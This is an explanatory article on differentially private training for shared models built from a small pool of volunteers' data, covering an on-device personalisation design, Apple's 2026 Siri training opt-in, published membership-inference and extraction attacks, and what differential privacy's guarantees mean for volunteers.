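# Differentially private training of shared models built from volunteers' data

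## Whose data is unprotected when end users' data stay on their devices?

Differentially private training fits a machine-learning model to people's data while limiting what anyone can later learn from the model about any one of them. It matters whenever an organisation trains a model on some people's data and gives it to others, as is common with phones and wearable devices. A company or research group (the curator) collects data from a fairly small number of people (the volunteers), trains a first model on it, and sends that model to the devices of everyone who will use it (the end users), where it adapts to each owner using data that stay on the device. End users get strong privacy because nobody collects their data, but volunteers get much less because their data go into a model that everyone receives.

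### What training does to a model

A model here is a mathematical function that takes in measurements and produces a guess. It contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that make the guesses right on examples with known answers.

A phone can use a small model to guess which of six activities, such as walking or sitting, its owner is doing. The model's input is 43 numbers summarising ten seconds of readings from the phone's accelerometer (movement sensor). These numbers go to a middle layer of 128 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a separate parameter called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more parameter called a bias, and passes on the total if it is positive. Six output units, one for each activity, then combine the 128 results in much the same way, and the activity with the highest score is the guess. The middle layer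 has 43 × 128 weights and 128 biases, and the output layer has 128 × 6 weights and 6 biases, for a total of 6,406 parameters. The model consists of these parameters and the rules for combining them with the input.

Training starts from small random weights. The training program runs examples through the function, compares the guesses with the true answers, and works out for every parameter how fast the error would grow if that parameter rose slightly. The list of those rates is the gradient. A gradient step then moves each parameter a little way in the direction that shrinks the error:

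new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small constant that the curator picks. If a weight is 0.40, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.05, the new weight is 0.30. After hundreds of such steps, the guesses are usually much better. Retraining uses the same procedure but starts from the parameters that an earlier round of training found, and continues on new examples.

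For a weight in the first layer, the gradient from a single example is an error term multiplied by the input value. A volunteer's measurements therefore directly affect how much the parameters change during training, and the finished parameters are essentially the random starting values plus the sum of all these changes. A different group of volunteers would have produced different parameters, even though the parameters contain no obvious copy of the data.

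### The two-stage design

The phone example comes from Servia-Rodríguez, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Personal Model Training*, who wanted an alternative to the usual practice of sending everybody's data to the cloud. The opposite extreme would be to train a separate model for each person from that person's data alone. This is private, and earlier work on activity recognition had found it more accurate for the person concerned than a model built from other people's data. It is also a nuisance, because each user has to label a large number of examples by hand before the model is any good. Their design sits between the two and runs as follows:

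1. The curator trains a shared model on a cloud server. It uses public data if enough exist, and otherwise data that volunteers have agreed to hand over, perhaps in return for some incentive.
2. A new device registers with the server and requests the shared model. The server either approves the download or returns a list of other devices that can supply a copy.
3. The device begins making guesses with the shared model straight away. Meanwhile it collects its owner's sensor data and asks the owner to report what they were really doing, which turns the data into labelled examples.
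4. Once the device has enough examples, it retrains the shared model on them. The result is the personal model, which takes over the guessing and goes on adapting as more data arrive.

Neither the end user's data nor the personal model leaves the device. The second stage can run on modest hardware. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, retraining took tens of seconds and a single prediction took milliseconds.

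Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues tested the idea on an existing dataset of 5,418 accelerometer traces from 35 people, about 150 per person. Each person had carried an Android phone in a front trouser pocket while walking, jogging, climbing and descending stairs, sitting and standing. The researchers treated each person in turn as the end user and the other 34 as the volunteers, then compared three models on held-out traces from the end user. The shared model was trained only on the 34 volunteers' traces. A "local" model started from random weights and was trained only on the end user's traces. The personal model started from the shared model's parameters and was trained on the same end-user traces as the local one.

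With only a handful of traces, retraining made the model less accurate than the untouched shared model. From about 20 traces, on average, the personal model overtook the shared model and kept improving. A model trained from scratch needed more than 150 traces to match it. An end user who labels a few minutes of movement therefore gets a benefit that would otherwise take far more labelling, because the shared model has already learned from the volunteers' data.

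The figure of 20 is the more reliable of the two. The average participant had about 150 traces, and the researchers used at most 60 per cent of each person's traces for training, or roughly 90, so few participants can have had 150 to train on. The local model overtook the personal one at around 163 traces, but only one person in the dataset had that many available, and the researchers gave the result little weight.

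A second test, on sorting documents by topic, bears on how many volunteers such a system needs. The researchers built shared models from between 100 and 1,000 documents and measured how much each model helped a user who then trained on their own documents. Most of the gain came with the first tenth of the shared data, and returns fell off quickly after that. This makes recruitment easier, but a curator may then stop at a few dozen people, each of whom has a large influence on the result. In the activity test, every gradient step for the shared model used the whole training set, about 4,200 traces from 34 people. One volunteer supplied around 3 per cent of the data behind each step, and training could run for up to 1,000 passes.

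### The gap in the protection

An attacker who wants an end user's data has to break into that person's device. Some attacks probe a model to recover its training data or to find out whether the data included a particular record, but these fail against end users because the attacker never obtains the personal model. An attacker can probe the shared model, however, because anyone who registers a device receives it.

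Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that, for people who freely agreed to share their data, "we cannot assure the confidentiality of the data", and they liken these volunteers' position to that of big corporations' customers. The design thus takes most people out of the situation it was meant to fix but leaves the small group of volunteers in it. The volunteers may be worse off in one respect than a conventional cloud service's customers. Such a service can keep its model on its own servers and release only answers, whereas this design sends the model's parameters to every device, possibly through other users' devices, and the curator has no practical way to recall them.

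The data a volunteer gave and the fact that they took part are both at risk of exposure. Taking part can be sensitive even when the data is not. For example, a ten-second recording of someone walking reveals little, but if the curator recruited volunteers from a clinic for a movement disorder, knowing that someone took part reveals a diagnosis.

The paper makes an exception for data that are already public. Object recognition and work with text can draw on large amounts of material freely available on the internet, and the researchers see no need to guarantee its confidentiality. In their own document test, for example, Wikipedia articles serve as the shared data. They consider face recognition and speaker recognition to be applications where the people behind the training data would need protection. Volunteers' data probably need protection in general, since their design uses volunteers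 only where public data run short.

They propose differentially private training, which limits how much any one contribution can change the model and adds random noise to obscure the remaining influence. They mention it three times, each time as something a curator might do, and list it among possible extensions. They did not implement it and used ordinary training for the shared models in their experiments, so the paper does not measure how much the protection would reduce accuracy, or whether 20 traces would still be enough to improve on a noisier starting point.

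Differentially private training would fit the design unusually well as an extension. Of the five software components in the proposed architecture, only the one that trains the shared model in the cloud would have to change. Its output would still be a list of 6,406 numbers, which the device would download, use to make guesses and retrain exactly as before, with no extra computation. Personalisation doesn't reuse the volunteers' data, so the curator can deal with their privacy entirely while training the shared model, when it has a proper server and all the data in one place. The device would be affected only if the noise made the shared model worse.

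### Apple's opt-in of September 2026

In January, Apple (2026) stated that it did not use its users' private personal data or interactions to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its text and voice features. It used public, licensed and synthetic data and user studies instead. According to MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training*, Apple's machine-learning blog carried a similar promise until the end of August 2026, when the company added an exception for users who explicitly choose to help improve the models. In *Apple ouvre discrètement la porte à l’entraînement de ses IA*, Furno (2026) found that Apple's American privacy page included the exception in mid-September, while the French page still had the old wording.

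The general public got this choice on 14 September 2026, with iOS 27. Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that anyone who turns on the new Siri AI assistant now sees a screen asking them to help improve foundation models and Siri by letting Apple collect their text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate. The two buttons read "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". Apple had collected the same type of data under an earlier opt-in, according to a passage from Miller that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*. The change is that Apple will train its foundation models on this data.

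People who tap the first button are volunteers in much the same sense as the 34 people who carried phones. Two of Apple's foundation models, introduced in June 2026 with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, run on end users' devices. The setup text refers to foundation models in general, so it is unclear whether volunteers' speech will be used to train those two or only models on Apple's servers. If it is used to train those two, parameters that depend on the volunteers' speech will be stored on many other people's phones.

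End users get protection similar to that of the 2017 design, though slightly less strict. Apple processes many requests entirely on the device and sends more demanding ones to a server system, Private Cloud Compute, which Apple says neither retains the data nor lets Apple see them. Apple does store some information about everyone's Siri requests, such as their category and whether they succeeded. It also stores search queries unless the user turns that off.

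Volunteers agree to considerably more. Under the terms in Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, the company will collect, store and review the audio and text of what they say to Siri, Dictation and Translate, and their conversation history if they use the Siri app. Apple files this material under a random, device-generated identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the person's Apple Account or email address. On the setup screen, as quoted by MacTechNews, Apple adds that it takes steps to remove personal details.

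Apple refers these volunteers to its page *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, which names only the older opt-in programme. Under that programme, Apple may keep recordings and transcripts for up to two years, or longer for the small subset that staff have reviewed. Only Apple employees may listen to the audio.

These measures control who can hear the stored recordings, how long they are kept, and how easily someone could trace them to an account. None of them limits what a model can learn from a recording during training. If a person dictates a message containing their name and address, both appear in the text, whatever identifier is attached to it. That person's privacy then depends largely on how well Apple's unspecified removal steps work.

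Neither set of terms mentions differential privacy. Apple may use it in training without saying so, but someone deciding between the two buttons has no such promise. By contrast, in *iCloud Analytics & Privacy*, which covers a separate programme for analysing account data such as snippets of email, Apple promises to analyse the data only after applying "privacy preserving techniques such as differential privacy".

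## What can the shared model reveal about a volunteer?

The fact that a volunteer's data was used in training can be worth hiding even from someone who already has that data. Suppose a hospital trains a dosing model only on data from patients with HIV and releases it in an app. An employer has one worker's results from a routine blood test, which show nothing unusual. If the employer can work out from the model that those results were in the training data, it learns that the worker has HIV. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, call such a setting a "confidential context".

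Some of what people can infer from a model comes from general patterns, not from a leak about volunteers. If the dosing model shows that a certain blood pattern goes with a poor response to a drug, anyone with that pattern learns something about themselves, even if they never took part. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that no useful model can avoid this, because a valid pattern holds for the whole population. They therefore looked for what a model reveals about its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

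### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the curator trained the model on it. Shokri and colleagues introduced this attack on machine-learning models. It works because training usually makes the model's error a little lower on the training records than on similar new ones.

A low error on a record is weak evidence that the record was in the training data, because some records are easy. Any activity model will do well on a recording of someone sitting still, for example. The attacker needs to know what error to expect on this record with and without it in the training data. To find out, the attacker trains imitations of the target model, called shadow models, on data the attacker chooses.

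Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to tell from a shadow model's output whether a record was in its training set, then applied it to the target. They could only send the target inputs and read its outputs. On 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94 per cent against models trained by Google's online service and 74 per cent against those trained by Amazon's, where guessing would give 50. For records of hospital stays it was over 70 per cent.

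Many researchers now use a refinement called the likelihood-ratio attack, which Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, set out as follows:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models with the same design as the target, about half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. The attacker measures each shadow model's error on the record and fits one bell curve to the "with" errors and another to the "without" errors.
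3. The attacker measures the real model's error on the record and divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.

Say the errors average 0.2 with the record and 0.5 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the real model's error is 0.25, that error is about 20 times as likely with the record as without it. The attacker picks a threshold for this ratio and treats any record above it as a member of the training set.

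### Reading an attack's success

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the harm an attack can do. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of outsiders that it wrongly flags. Since outsiders usually far outnumber members, even a small false-positive rate can mean that most of the people flagged are outsiders. If an attack flags all 34 volunteers in a town of 100,000 people, along with 1 per cent of everyone else, the attacker gets a list of about 1,034 names, of which about 1,000 are wrong.

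Jebreel and colleagues use a formula that takes this into account:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Precision is the share of flagged people who really took part, p is the chance that someone took part before the attacker looks at the model, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack on the whole town would have a precision of about 25 per cent. If the attacker knows that the volunteers came from a clinic with 300 patients, the precision would be 99 per cent. A volunteer is therefore much more exposed to someone who knows them a little, such as an employer, an insurer or a former partner. Researchers now usually report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, often 0.1 per cent.

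Another common measure is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outsider, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC includes thresholds that no sensible attacker would use, an attack with a modest AUC can still identify a few people with near certainty.

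The results are fairly reassuring for large language models trained in the usual way. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 shadow models, which they call reference models, to run the likelihood-ratio attack on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model made one pass through millions of web texts. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC in practical settings ranged only from 0.547 to 0.699.

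A volunteer pool looks more like the data for fine-tuning, in which a curator trains a large existing model further on a smaller private dataset. Attacks work better on fine-tuned models. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that its own attack identified 12 to 17 per cent of the training records in three models fine-tuned on healthcare text, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On a set of medical instructions, it identified 27 to 54 per cent.

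How the curator fine-tunes the model also strongly affects how many training records an attack can detect. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the attack detected 82.6 per cent of the training records when fine-tuning changed all the parameters, but only 1.5 per cent with the same model and data under LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

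### Attacks on everything one person gave

These results concern single records, but a volunteer usually gives many. The 35 people in the phone study each supplied about 150 recordings, and an attacker can combine the evidence from all of them. If each of 50 independent recordings favours membership by 1.1 to 1, together they favour it by 117 to 1. Recordings from one person are not independent, so the true gain is smaller, but it can still be large.

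*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) measured this gain in a setting close to a small volunteer pool. The models forecast either brain-wave recordings from hospital patients or the electricity use of Portuguese households. Each training set held data from only 20 people or households, with nearly 15,000 overlapping records from each one. The attacker could query the model but not see its parameters, and had to tell those 20 from 20 others.

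The attacker trains the shadow models on data from these same 40 candidates in the stronger version of the attack, and only on other people's data in the weaker version. The table gives the best result among the attacks tested, averaged over five runs. N-HiTS and LSTM are forecasting model designs, and N-HiTS is newer and more accurate.

| Data and model | Single records found, stronger attacker (0.1% false positives) | People or households found, stronger attacker (no false positives) | People or households found, weaker attacker (no false positives) |
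|---|---|---|---|
| Brain waves, N-HiTS | 23% | 100% | 42% |
| Brain waves, LSTM | 4% | 41% | 19% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 7% | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 5% | 38% | 9% |

A curator who tested only single records would badly underestimate the risk to people. One version of the likelihood-ratio attack identified 7.41 per cent of the single brain-wave records used to train the N-HiTS model, but all 20 of the people. The results were strong even when the attacker had only a small fraction of a person's data.

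The 100 per cent result is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. First, the stronger attacker needs data from every volunteer. A real attacker will more often have data from one target and some strangers, so the real risk probably lies between the figures in the last two columns. Second, "no false positives" means none among 20 outsiders per run, which is too few to rule out a false-positive rate of a few per cent. That rate would matter little to an attacker checking 50 patients at a clinic, but searching a whole town would produce too many false matches for the attack to be useful.

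Jebreel and colleagues reviewed the most cited attacks on classifiers and concluded that none posed a serious privacy threat under realistic conditions, so curators who defend against them may lose accuracy without any benefit. They consider an attack a serious threat only if it works on a competitive model that does not overfit, reaches a precision of at least 95 per cent when one candidate in ten is a member, and takes much less computation than training the target. They also require that the training data make a sensitive disclosure possible.

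This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but it applies less to a small pool. The computing needed to imitate a model hardly protects one with 6,406 parameters, since an ordinary laptop could train hundreds of imitations. Overfitting is also hard to avoid with 20 people. Johansson and colleagues stopped training early to limit it, yet the N-HiTS model's relative error on brain waves was still 0.14 for people in its training set and 0.22 for new people.

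There is less evidence for activity recognition itself. *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (2024) reports attacks on five datasets with accuracy and recall of up to 92 per cent. However, those attacks targeted models that individual devices had trained and uploaded, which are probably easier to attack than a single model trained on everyone's data.

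### Recovering the data itself

A shared model can leak the content of a volunteer's data through extraction and reconstruction. In verbatim extraction, an attacker gets a language model to produce a passage from its training data, usually by supplying the words that came before it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a private detail has to appear in the data before it can be extracted. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained on the data for three passes. They then prompted each model with the text preceding each detail. In two of the four models, they recovered at least half of the details that appeared ten times. A third model needed 50 appearances to reach half, and the fourth never did. A volunteer who ends every dictated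 message with their phone number could easily repeat it ten times.

An attacker can sometimes extract text that appeared only once in the training data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,000 passages that each appeared once in its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each passage, generated 20 continuations and picked the most likely one. It matched the next 50 tokens exactly for about half of the passages. The passages came from a benchmark made for extraction contests, so this is not an estimate for ordinary training text.

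A model can also produce an exact match by chance. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. When they did this with Wikipedia passages, a model with 32 billion parameters completed unseen ten-token endings about a quarter as often as endings from its training data, so about 24 per cent of the apparent extractions were false positives.

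Health records raise the same difficulty, because a model that correctly predicts a patient's diagnosis may have memorized that patient's record or may have learned from other patients. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes patient-level tests to help tell the two apart.

An extraction that passes Cooper and colleagues' test reveals a text and shows that it was in the training data, but a successful membership inference does not mean that anyone can extract the record. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. Noor and colleagues likewise found that membership scores did not reliably identify the details they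 could extract. A curator who tries to extract volunteers' data and fails has therefore learned little about whether an attacker could detect that the data was used in training.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker searches for a set of training inputs that would have produced the released model's parameters. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) applied this search to a small network trained on 100 pictures and recovered images that looked the same as the originals. The conditions favoured the attacker, who also knew the last layer's random starting weights. That layer was also large, with four times as many parameters as there were pixel values in all 100 pictures.

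The phone model's 6,406 parameters are far too few to determine all of the roughly 180,000 numbers in its training set of about 4,200 recordings, though they might still reveal part of an unusual recording. A language model with billions of parameters, fine-tuned on a few thousand people's messages, could carry a greater risk of exposing its training data.

An attacker also needs some idea of what the data look like. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) analyses an attacker who has all the parameters but knows nothing about the training samples. The true training set satisfies the attacker's equations, but very different sets can too, so the attacker can't tell from the equations alone which is right. This gives volunteers only limited protection, because anyone with a phone can record accelerometer data while walking and learn what such data look like.

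### What raises the risk in a small pool

The number of volunteers matters because each person's influence shrinks as others join. Johansson and colleagues varied the number of households used to train the electricity model from 10 to 40 and found that attacks became less successful as the number grew. Tobaben and colleagues found that, for fine-tuned image classifiers, an attack's advantage (its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate) varies roughly inversely with the square root of the number of examples per class, so four times as much data roughly halves it. Models trained from scratch, as the phone model was, leaked more than this relationship predicted.

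Unusual people benefit much less from a larger pool. Quadrupling the data cut the advantage by only about 30 per cent for the most exposed record. In Tobaben and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, the limit on a record's exposure rises with its distance from the average of its class. An ordinary walker resembles many others, so the shared model makes much the same guesses with or without that person's data. If only one volunteer walks with a severe limp, the shared model will probably do well on that gait only if it was trained on that volunteer's data. In a medical pool, people with the rarest conditions may therefore be the easiest to detect.

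Repeated passes over the data increase the risk. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 140 million parameters for ten passes, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. At the lowest false-positive rates, however, later passes sometimes gave the attacker fewer true positives.

Their results also suggest that small datasets are dangerous partly because curators train on them so many times. With a single pass, the AUC peaked at around a million texts and was lower for much smaller datasets. With several passes over about 524,000 texts, the attack did better than on the full set of roughly 7 million, and its success rose faster in the first few passes. Training for the phone model could run for up to 1,000 passes over data from 34 people.

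Most of these membership attacks used only the model's outputs, but every device also receives its parameters. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that the best possible attack on a model trained with ordinary gradient methods does need the parameters. Researchers had long thought that having them made little difference, partly because of a proof that outputs are enough, but that proof relies on an assumption that ordinary gradient training doesn't satisfy. The paper's attack beat earlier ones in simple settings. However, it also uses the rest of the training data, so it suits a curator testing a model better than a stranger who receives the model on a phone.

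*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the model's parameters but needs no other training data when it runs. The attacker changes the parameters slightly to raise the model's error on one record, then measures how far the model's internal values move. This did much better than attacks based on outputs alone, but some of the "outsiders" in the tests were questions paired with wrong answers, so the attack may have partly separated true statements from false ones.

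So it's still unclear how much an attacker gains from having the parameters, but the curator has to plan for attacks that don't exist yet. The curator can't take the parameters back once they're released, so anyone who kept a copy can try each new attack on it for as long as the volunteers' secrets matter.

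## What does differential privacy promise a volunteer?

To protect volunteers from future attacks as well as known ones, a curator needs a limit that holds for every possible attack. Differential privacy provides one by restricting how much any one person's data can change the outcome of training. It is a property of the training procedure, not of any single model it produces.

### The definition

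Suppose that 34 people volunteer, and one of them is Ana. Let D be the data from all 34 and D′ the data from the other 33. Two datasets that differ by one person in this way are neighbouring datasets. Let M be the training procedure, which takes in a dataset and produces a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets in either order, and for every set S of possible models:

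P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means the chance of getting a model in S from one dataset is at most e^ε times the chance of getting one from the other dataset, plus δ, where e is about 2.718. S can be any set of models, such as all those that recognise a severe limp.

The probabilities come from random noise that the curator adds during training. Without randomness, the curator could not keep the promise, because an attacker who knew everyone else's data could run the training once with Ana's data and once without, and see which result matched the released model.

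If ε and δ are both zero, the procedure's output doesn't depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, 7.4 when ε is 2 and 2,981 when ε is 8. Raising ε from 1 to 8 therefore weakens the guarantee by far more than a factor of eight.

The term δ allows for rare exceptions, which could be severe. A procedure that published each volunteer's full data with probability δ, and otherwise released nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeats the usual advice to keep δ far below 1 divided by the number of records. In a small pool, a δ that seems to follow this advice can still be too large. With 34 volunteers, a δ of 0.001 is well below 1/34, but the procedure above would still have a 3 per cent chance of exposing someone. The usual training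 methods don't fail this way, because they also satisfy the definition for any smaller δ, with some larger ε.

One "person" here means everything that one volunteer gave. Many published guarantees cover only a single record, which is a weaker promise.

### The participation argument

Ana worries that her insurer will study the released model and refuse to cover her. Let S be the set of models that would lead the insurer to refuse. If the chance of refusal would be 1 per cent without her data, then with her data it is at most 2.7 per cent at ε = 1, or 1.1 per cent at ε = 0.1 (plus δ in each case). These limits hold however the insurer reaches its decision and whatever else it knows about her.

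This argument comes from *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011), which also uses an insurer as an example. Any consequence of releasing the model, good or bad, for Ana or anyone else, is about as likely whether or not she joins, so she has little to lose by joining.

Dwork summarises the promise to a volunteer as "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise", which is stronger than the mathematical guarantee. The definition allows the chance of a bad outcome to rise by a factor of up to e^ε. At ε = 8, a 1 per cent chance could become a certainty, and a one-in-a-million chance could become 0.3 per cent. The argument should therefore persuade Ana only if ε is small or the outcome she fears is already very unlikely. The guarantee also covers only the consequences of the model's release, so it doesn't protect her if a neighbour sees her walk into the clinic to volunteer.

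The insurer's method doesn't matter because nothing anyone does to a differentially private output, without going back to the original data, can weaken the guarantee. To prove this post-processing theorem, let f be any procedure that takes in a model and produces a result, and let T be any set of results. The result falls in T exactly when the model belongs to the set of models that f turns into members of T. That set is one of the sets S in the definition, so the inequality already covers it. If f makes random choices, the same reasoning applies to each possible choice, and therefore to their average.

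In the two-stage design, the curator can therefore compress the shared model, and an end user's device can retrain it on that user's data, without any further loss of privacy for the volunteers. Any future attack on a stored copy is also post-processing, so the same guarantee applies.

### Leaving a person out or swapping one in

The meaning of ε depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined, and two definitions are common. The one above adds or removes a person. In the replace-one definition, both datasets have 34 people, but another person's data replace Ana's. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses the replace-one definition by default.

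The add-or-remove definition of differential privacy hides whether Ana took part at all. Training with her data must give nearly the same distribution of models as training without it, so the procedure can't even output the exact number of volunteers. The replace-one definition compares training on Ana's data with training on a substitute's. It hides what Ana contributed and whether she or the substitute took part, but the number of volunteers can be public.

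Publishing the number of volunteers is usually harmless, but it can reveal who took part. Suppose a clinic invites all 34 of its patients to volunteer and the curator announces that the model has 34 volunteers. Everyone now knows that every patient took part, yet the announcement satisfies the replace-one definition at every ε.

A guarantee of the first type implies one of the second type with at most twice the ε. Let D be the dataset with Ana, D₀ the dataset without her, and D′ the dataset in which Ben takes her place. D and D₀ differ by one person, and so do D₀ and D′. With δ = 0, applying the definition twice gives:

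P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] = e^(2ε) × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The reverse doesn't hold, as the head count shows.

Ponomareva and colleagues consider a replace-one guarantee roughly "twice as strong" as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε. In their example, each person contributes a number between −1 and 1 to a sum. Adding a person changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2, so hiding the replacement takes more noise. A volunteer comparing two products therefore needs to know which guarantee each ε refers to. Below, ε refers to the add-or-remove guarantee unless labeled replace-one.

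### The limit on membership inference

A membership attack is a rule that looks at the model and declares that Ana took part or that she didn't. Let S be the set of models for which the rule declares that she did. If she did take part, the chance of a model in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If she didn't, it is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

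The limit holds for every rule, including rules that use the model's parameters and everyone else's data. With a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an attack can detect Ana at most 2.7 per cent of the time at ε = 1 and 7.4 per cent at ε = 2. At ε = 8, the formula sets no limit because it gives 2,981 per cent, which is above 100.

*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) gives a second inequality, derived by applying the definition to the models that the rule classifies as trained without Ana's data. It doesn't help much here because it still allows a true-positive rate of 99.97 per cent at ε = 8.

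The definition also limits how far the model can change an attacker's mind. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the attacker's odds that Ana took part by the ratio of how likely that model was with her data to how likely it was without. When δ is zero, this ratio is at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach odds of at most 2.7 to 1, a belief of 73 per cent. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the best possible membership attack.

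The table applies this rule to the two situations from the previous section, one where the attacker knows that the 34 volunteers came from a clinic with 300 patients and one where the attacker knows that they came from a town of 100,000 people.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest belief, starting at even odds | Highest belief, starting at 34 in 300 | Highest belief, starting at 34 in 100,000 |
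|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 26% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% | 49% | 0.25% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.97% | 99.7% | 50% |

An ε of 2 protects a volunteer well against a stranger searching the whole town, but an attacker who already suspects her could become fairly confident the suspicion is right. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone doesn't rule out an attacker becoming nearly certain about any of the clinic's patients.

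These are upper limits on what any attacker could achieve, and limits calculated from a single pair of ε and δ are often too high. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, recommend using the procedure's whole trade-off curve, which shows the lowest possible false-negative rate for each false-positive rate.

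The curve is easy to work out if the curator adds bell-curve noise and uses all the volunteers' data at every step, as the phone model's training did. Detecting Ana is then at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single random number came from, where both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are a distance μ apart. For ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, μ is about 1.67. An attack with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can then detect her at most about 25 per cent of the time, and an attack that starts at even odds can be right at most about 80 per cent of the time. An unlucky training run could still make the attacker much surer than that. Protection at ε = 8 is weak, but stronger than the 99.97 per cent figure suggests.

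### From presence to content

The definition mentions only whether a person is in the data, but it also limits how accurately an attacker can reconstruct that person's record. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, explain the link with an attacker who knows all the training data except one record and has two candidates for that record. If the attacker can reconstruct the missing record with an error of less than half the distance between the candidates, the reconstruction will always be closer to the true one, so the attacker can tell which was in the data. Reconstruction this accurate is therefore impossible if no attacker can tell which candidate was in the data.

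The reverse is not true in general. The attack on language models identified hundreds of training texts that the researchers could not extract. However, Levi and Dagan (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* that membership inference leads to reconstruction when the attacker can choose the distribution that the training data come from. Their attacker lists candidate records and runs a very precise membership test on each. A similar approach could work on real data whenever the list is short. If an attacker knows all but four digits of Ana's phone number, only 10,000 numbers are left to test. The test would need a false-positive rate well below 1 in 10,000, since even a rate of 1 per cent would flag about 100 wrong numbers.

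### Why content can be safe when presence is not

Reconstructing a record takes much more information than detecting it, so a guarantee too weak to hide presence can still protect content. The participation argument shows why. Let κ (kappa) be the attacker's best chance of guessing Ana's secret without any help from her data. An attack on a model trained without her can't do better than κ. A correct guess is just another consequence of releasing the model, so her joining can raise its chance to at most:

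e^ε × κ

Balle and colleagues prove this limit for δ = 0, and versions of it for the type of noise curators normally use. The limit stays useful at larger values of ε when κ is smaller.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) treats membership inference as a choice between two candidates and reconstruction as a choice among many. In one example, the attacker wants to read a four-digit number plate in a training photo, so κ is 1 in 10,000. The attacker's chance of success is at most 0.03 per cent at ε = 1 and 0.07 per cent at ε = 2. At ε = 8, where the table above shows almost no protection against membership inference, the limit is about 30 per cent. For a secret number with seven unknown digits, the limit at ε = 8 is 0.03 per cent.

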